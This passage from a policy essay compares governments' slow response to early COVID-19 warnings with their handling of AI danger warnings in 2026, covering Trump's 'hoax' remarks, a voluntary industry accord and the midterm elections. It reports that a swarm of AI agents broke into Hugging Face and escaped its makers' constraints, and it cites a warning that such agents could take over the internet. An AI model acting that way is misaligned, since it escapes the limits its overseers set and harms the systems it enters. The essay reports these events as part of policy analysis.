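There is also a respectable argument for delay. Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI might change society, told 80,000 Hours that a pause in development would achieve much more at a later stage, and that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance to pause then. Whitty and Vallance made a similar argument about the public's patience with lockdowns. Shulman may be right, but a government that follows his advice has to recognize when that stage has arrived, and in March 2020 Britain's advisers thought they had more time than they did.

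### Counting harm and recognising success

Health authorities published COVID-19 deaths every day. The nearest equivalent for AI is much cruder. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that has listed about 14,800 AI incidents and hazards found in news reports. One entry, from May 2026, concerns AI-powered turrets that worked as intended when Ukraine used them to shoot down enemy drones. Because the total mixes such events with accidents, it gives a leader little idea of whether the danger is growing.

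Official reporting rules may also miss incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents to escalate and tested them on ten real and constructed cases, including cyberattacks and psychological harm. The criteria systematically missed some incidents when the definitions or data behind them had gaps. Ten cases are too few to estimate how many incidents go unreported, but a similar problem occurred in early 2020, when surveillance missed most infections.

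Even a perfect count of AI incidents would be less useful than a perfect count of COVID-19 deaths. The first COVID-19 deaths were the same kind of harm as the later ones, so anyone who knew the doubling time could work out how soon 10 might become 10,000. An AI system breaking into a company is a different kind of harm from human extinction, and experts disagree about whether such break-ins make extinction more likely.

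Investigators may also struggle to trace harm to AI. If someone used AI to design a virus, the virus might carry no sign of it, and scientists have not even settled where COVID-19 came from. Cyberattacks leave better evidence, such as code changes made faster than any person could make them. Because harm from AI is hard to count and trace, leaders are more likely to discount warnings about it than they were to discount the virus.

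If a government restrains AI and no disaster follows, critics can call the threat a false alarm, as they could with COVID-19 in 2020. But voters in New Zealand could see what the virus had done in Italy and New York. A worldwide AI disaster would harm every country, so if it were prevented, voters would have no harmed country to compare with their own. Leaders can therefore expect even less credit for preventing the worst AI dangers than for containing COVID-19.

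Officials can sometimes get credit for preventing lesser harms. Around 1960 the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress then required rigorous trials for new drugs. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses this case to argue for regulating AI. Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them because other countries had approved the drug. A leader who kept a harmful AI product off the market might get similar credit if it did damage abroad.

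Governments can also test AI systems before release, which gives them a kind of evidence they lacked in January 2020. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm, and recommends modelling and simulation as evidence for policy. A leader with an alarming test result could show it to voters before anyone was hurt. Critics could still respond that the developer had since fixed the fault.

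### Growth, rivals and lobbyists

Letting the virus spread did not protect the economy for long, because customers stayed away from shops even without government orders. But AI can raise output and share prices for years before anything goes badly wrong, and restraining it gives up some of those gains at once. A leader is therefore more likely to discount signs of danger from AI than from the virus in 2020, especially if he treats the stock market as a measure of his own success, as Trump did.

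Voters may not share investors' enthusiasm for AI. *Warning shots* suggests that job losses could turn the public against AI even without a catastrophe. In February 2020, Trump's interests in share prices and re-election both encouraged him to sound calm. If AI raised share prices but put many people out of work, those interests would conflict, and an approaching election might make a leader more willing to restrain AI.

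Rivalry between states probably makes the largest difference. New Zealand could close its border and protect its own people whatever other countries did. Suppose instead that two countries are developing powerful AI and each has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The combined risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If one country stops, the risk is still 10%, and the other country takes the lead. The numbers are invented and assume that neither country's choice affects how careful the other is. But they illustrate why a leader who fully believed a warning might still play it down at home, since admitting the danger would create pressure to stop alone. Shah was more hopeful in 2020, and thought countries could agree not to build powerful AI if nobody could find a way to make it safe.

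The hack of July 2026 showed how rivalry can make a warning about AI a reason to develop it faster. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models kept refusing requests that resembled hacking. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should therefore support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict such models, but said they would then have to help defend the organisations that lost access to them.

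Restaurants and airlines had reason to oppose restrictions in 2020, but no industry made its money from the virus itself. AI companies sell the product a government would be restricting, and they know more about it than officials do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding how to regulate them, though it does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. Organised lobbying therefore makes leaders more likely to discount signs of AI danger, although how much more likely depends on what the companies ask for.

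Some of the loudest warnings come from AI companies themselves, which gives leaders another way to dismiss them. Kahn and Forlini report that many people suspect such warnings of being marketing, because calling a model dangerous also makes it sound capable. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, a leading AI developer, of "fearmongering" to obtain rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. He may have been right about the commercial advantage, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. In early 2020 leaders heard about the virus mainly from public officials such as Whitty and Messonnier, who had no commercial interest in warning them.

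## How governments have treated warnings about AI

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked governments to help them slow down, and Donald Trump called the danger they described a hoax. This is the most direct test so far of whether leaders discount early signs of danger from AI. It is an imperfect test because nobody yet knows how large the danger is, whereas anyone can compare what Trump said about the virus in February 2020 with what happened in March.

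### The warnings

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. It was the first of several incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

Some of the people who build AI have warned that it could wipe out humanity. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said this could happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 10%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Miliardowa wyprzedaż na Wall Street*.

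On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). Unlike most warnings about AI, his has a time frame, March to September 2027. If no such takeover happens by then, critics will call the warning a false alarm, and Amodei will be able to answer that the guardrails worked.

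He asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

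### What Trump said and did

In Ireland that weekend, Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," and told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. On Monday 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Rzeczpospolita reports that Trump also reminded AI companies of the government's criminal and regulatory powers over them, and told "traitors" to beware. His anger in 2020 at Messonnier, the health official who warned the public about COVID-19, is known only through unnamed sources, but this time he openly attacked the people giving the warning.

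Trump did not deny that the hacks had happened, but argued that federal law enforcement could deal with anyone who misused AI. Law enforcement would help against criminals who use chatbots, but in July the AI agents themselves had gone beyond what their makers intended.

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, internal teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

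On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, about six weeks before the start of the period Amodei had warned about.

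| Date in 2026 | Federal action | What it required of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order on government review of new models | Nothing, since companies choose whether to take part |
| June | Ban on two Anthropic models | Withdrawal for about two weeks |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nothing enforceable |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Nothing yet |
| 3 December | Meeting to set dates for the accord | An outside auditor by 31 December and minimum controls by 31 January 2027, both voluntary |

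CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the December dates. These dates made the accord more specific than it was in September and committed the companies to checking that their models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what went wrong in July.

After the same meeting, the White House said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but it does not address later dangers, and neither did Azar's assurance in February 2020 that the immediate risk from the virus was low.

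Almost everything in the table leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as before. Pulejo and Querubín found a similar pattern in 2020, when presidents facing re-election held back on closing workplaces but not on information campaigns. The accord had some substance, since outside auditors may find problems that a company would rather not look for. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, which would be a considerable change.

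### The June ban

The strongest evidence against the prediction is that in June 2026, before the hack, Trump's government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The government relied on export controls because there was no AI safety law to use.

The government acted on a fear about what might happen, even though this hurt a leading American company, so it did not discount every early sign of danger. Garekar calls the power a "kill switch". Trump cited his treatment of Anthropic in September as proof that he could keep AI safe.

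However, the ban hurt one company, Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk. The ban would be better evidence of concern about the technology if the government had treated a friendlier company the same way. The ban also concerned hacking, a danger that officials understood well and that Trump never called a hoax.

### What growth and share prices depend on

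Trump had a larger economic reason to sound calm about AI than about the virus. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. That figure overstates how much the economy depended on AI, because some of the spending was unrelated to AI, much of the equipment was imported, and Furman thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since late 2022.

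Investors reacted badly to Amodei's essay. On 14 September the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.2% in early trading to a six-week low, according to a Reuters report relayed in enikos.gr's *Φάρσα η προειδοποίηση ότι η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη μπορεί να καταστρέψει την ανθρωπότητα*. That was much smaller than the Dow's 3.5% fall on 24 February 2020, but SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo. Steve Sosnick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, said that a slowdown in AI spending would affect the whole economy, because AI investment was what kept it moving so fast.

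Investors sold shares in February 2020 because they feared the virus, but most of those who sold in September 2026 seem to have feared the precaution, a slowdown in AI development. Gene Munster, an investor who thought the falls excessive, argued that the companies would not slow down measurably, and did not try to show that AI was safe. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), shares in CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, rose by almost 14% that day. Investors apparently took the danger of hacking seriously.

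This gives a leader more power over share prices than he had in 2020. Trump could not stop the virus by saying it would disappear, and prices fell anyway. But he can promise that the government will not slow AI down, and largely keep that promise. He made it on the afternoon of the share price falls, in a phone call to Huang in front of a conference audience. Huang told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

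Trump himself gave growth as a reason. He wrote that AI and data centres would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders the technology was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth".

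These remarks are about growth, whereas in New Delhi in 2020 Trump talked directly about share prices. The Greek account says he posted to support the value of AI companies, but that claim is inferred from the timing of the post. The falls in share prices cannot explain his position, because he had already rejected a slowdown while in Ireland, before Wall Street opened. He had also revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight in January 2025.

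Trump's personal investments are another possible motive. His financial disclosures for 2026 list purchases of millions of dollars of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other technology companies, according to *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, a New Republic article hostile to him. The disclosures show that he stood to lose money from a slowdown, but not that this influenced him.

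### Rivalry, doubt and enthusiasm

Trump cited China as his reason for refusing to slow down, and his officials agreed. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He argued that leading in AI would make it easier to deal with the dangers, including those from America's adversaries.

Amodei's proposal included an agreement for both countries to slow down, which Trump should have welcomed if rivalry were the only obstacle. But on 29 September he said that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He may have doubted that China would keep its word. After visiting China later in the autumn, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, "at least on a minimal basis", as HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports in Greek. Asked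 what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. This was still a notable concession, because he had said in September that a strong president was a sufficient guardrail.

Chinese officials also sent mixed signals. Trump claimed that Xi had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that weekend that AI threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*. An American president who wanted to work with China on AI risks could have used that warning as a starting point.

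Real doubt about the danger explains more of what Trump said. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance also found it strange that so many AI companies were begging the government for rules (*«Φάρσα» χαρακτηρίζει ο Τραμπ την προειδοποίηση*). David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, again accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its rivals. He added that AI companies' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, because they could be liable for enormous damages if their products caused a serious cyberattack.

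Trump and Sacks made opposite arguments, because rules that protected the companies from competition would not bankrupt them. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, the people asking for them had no selfish reason to do so, which makes their warning more believable. Sacks has the better argument, but the liability he mentioned would be a good reason to slow down only if the products could do great damage.

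Trump also compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia, his two impeachments and climate change. He seems to have taken them as another attack by his opponents, although Musk, who supported Amodei, was a major Republican donor. If so, he could have sincerely disbelieved the warnings without looking into them.

His enthusiasm may have been just as sincere. He told the Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases and make the country rich will think needless delay does great harm. The virus, by contrast, had no benefits to weigh against its dangers.

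The public record of statements and official acts is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. It shows that he had heard the warnings and rejected them. Showing that he was downplaying the danger, and not simply mistaken about it, would require evidence such as the Woodward tapes, a briefing with his comments on it, or testimony from someone who was in the room.

### American states and Europe

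American states had already gone further than the federal government before the Hugging Face attack. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so Newsom had more reason than any other governor to avoid burdening them. New York also passed a law on advanced AI.

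Economic incentives may help explain Newsom's two decisions. He vetoed the bill that AI companies opposed most strongly and signed one that they could follow at little cost. He may also have signed the second bill because it was better drafted, since his own expert group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* between the two bills.

The European Union has both eased and tightened its rules. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, after the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. These duties deal mostly with discrimination and faulty decisions, so the delay is weak evidence of how Europe treats warnings of catastrophe. The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT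 and Claude, are more relevant because they cover severe risks from the most powerful models. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. European legislators had written these rules by 2024, well before most of the warnings described here, so they are one of the clearest cases of early action.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, its government had not introduced a bill. It had a large majority and did not have to face voters until 2029, so an imminent election cannot explain the delay. Ministers were promoting AI as a source of economic growth, and they may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

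### The midterm elections

Trump rejected the warnings seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. If he was trying to win votes, he seems to have misjudged voters. In August, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to a Heatmap survey cited by The New Republic. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

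One of Trump's posts on 14 September mentioned the election, at least indirectly. He blamed Democrats for the various hoaxes and added, "Hopefully, the Voters have seen the light!" He may have believed that voters would agree with him.

Trump played down the virus in 2020, when he could be re-elected, and dismissed the danger from AI at least as forcefully in 2026, when he could not run again. His own re-election therefore cannot explain his response to AI, though he still had his party, his reputation and his investments to think about. López Obrador showed in 2020 that a president can put the economy first without a campaign of his own.

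Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped decide important races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used that anger in their campaigns and defeated sitting Republicans. Companies were building many data centres in both states. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

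It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. In an exit poll cited in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation), 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both could be true, because people asked about one subject often say that it matters but may still put prices or health care above it.

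The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which residents can see and may blame for higher electricity bills. HR NEWS attributes the backlash more to those bills than to abstract fears. So voters were voting against a cost they already felt, much as they reward relief after a disaster more than preparation before it. A politician could satisfy many of them by moving a data centre elsewhere, which would not reduce the risk from rogue agents.

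AI companies and investors had spent heavily to influence the result. Most of the money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and two networks took opposite sides:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules on AI | Light federal regulation |
| Main backers | Amodei and other advocates of AI safety | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others |
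| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's better record is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at close races and counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve races called by the morning after the election. Despite their spending, Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

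Leading the Future's best-known success was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone is a poor explanation for his defeat. The victory also led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million.

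*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI groups changed tactics before the vote in the face of opposition from both parties. According to HR NEWS' summary of Sledge's figures, the two largest networks of these groups spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election.

Some politicians facing elections moved away from Trump's position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state rules that the group's funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. If he is right, elections will make leaders take AI more seriously, the reverse of what Pulejo and Querubín found for lockdowns.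 Most voters had not yet been asked to give anything up for AI safety, whereas lockdowns had closed their workplaces in 2020.

Trump's public position did not change after his party lost Congress. About two weeks later, he said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. A new law would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. It would also need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so the industry can lose most of the close races and still block a bill.
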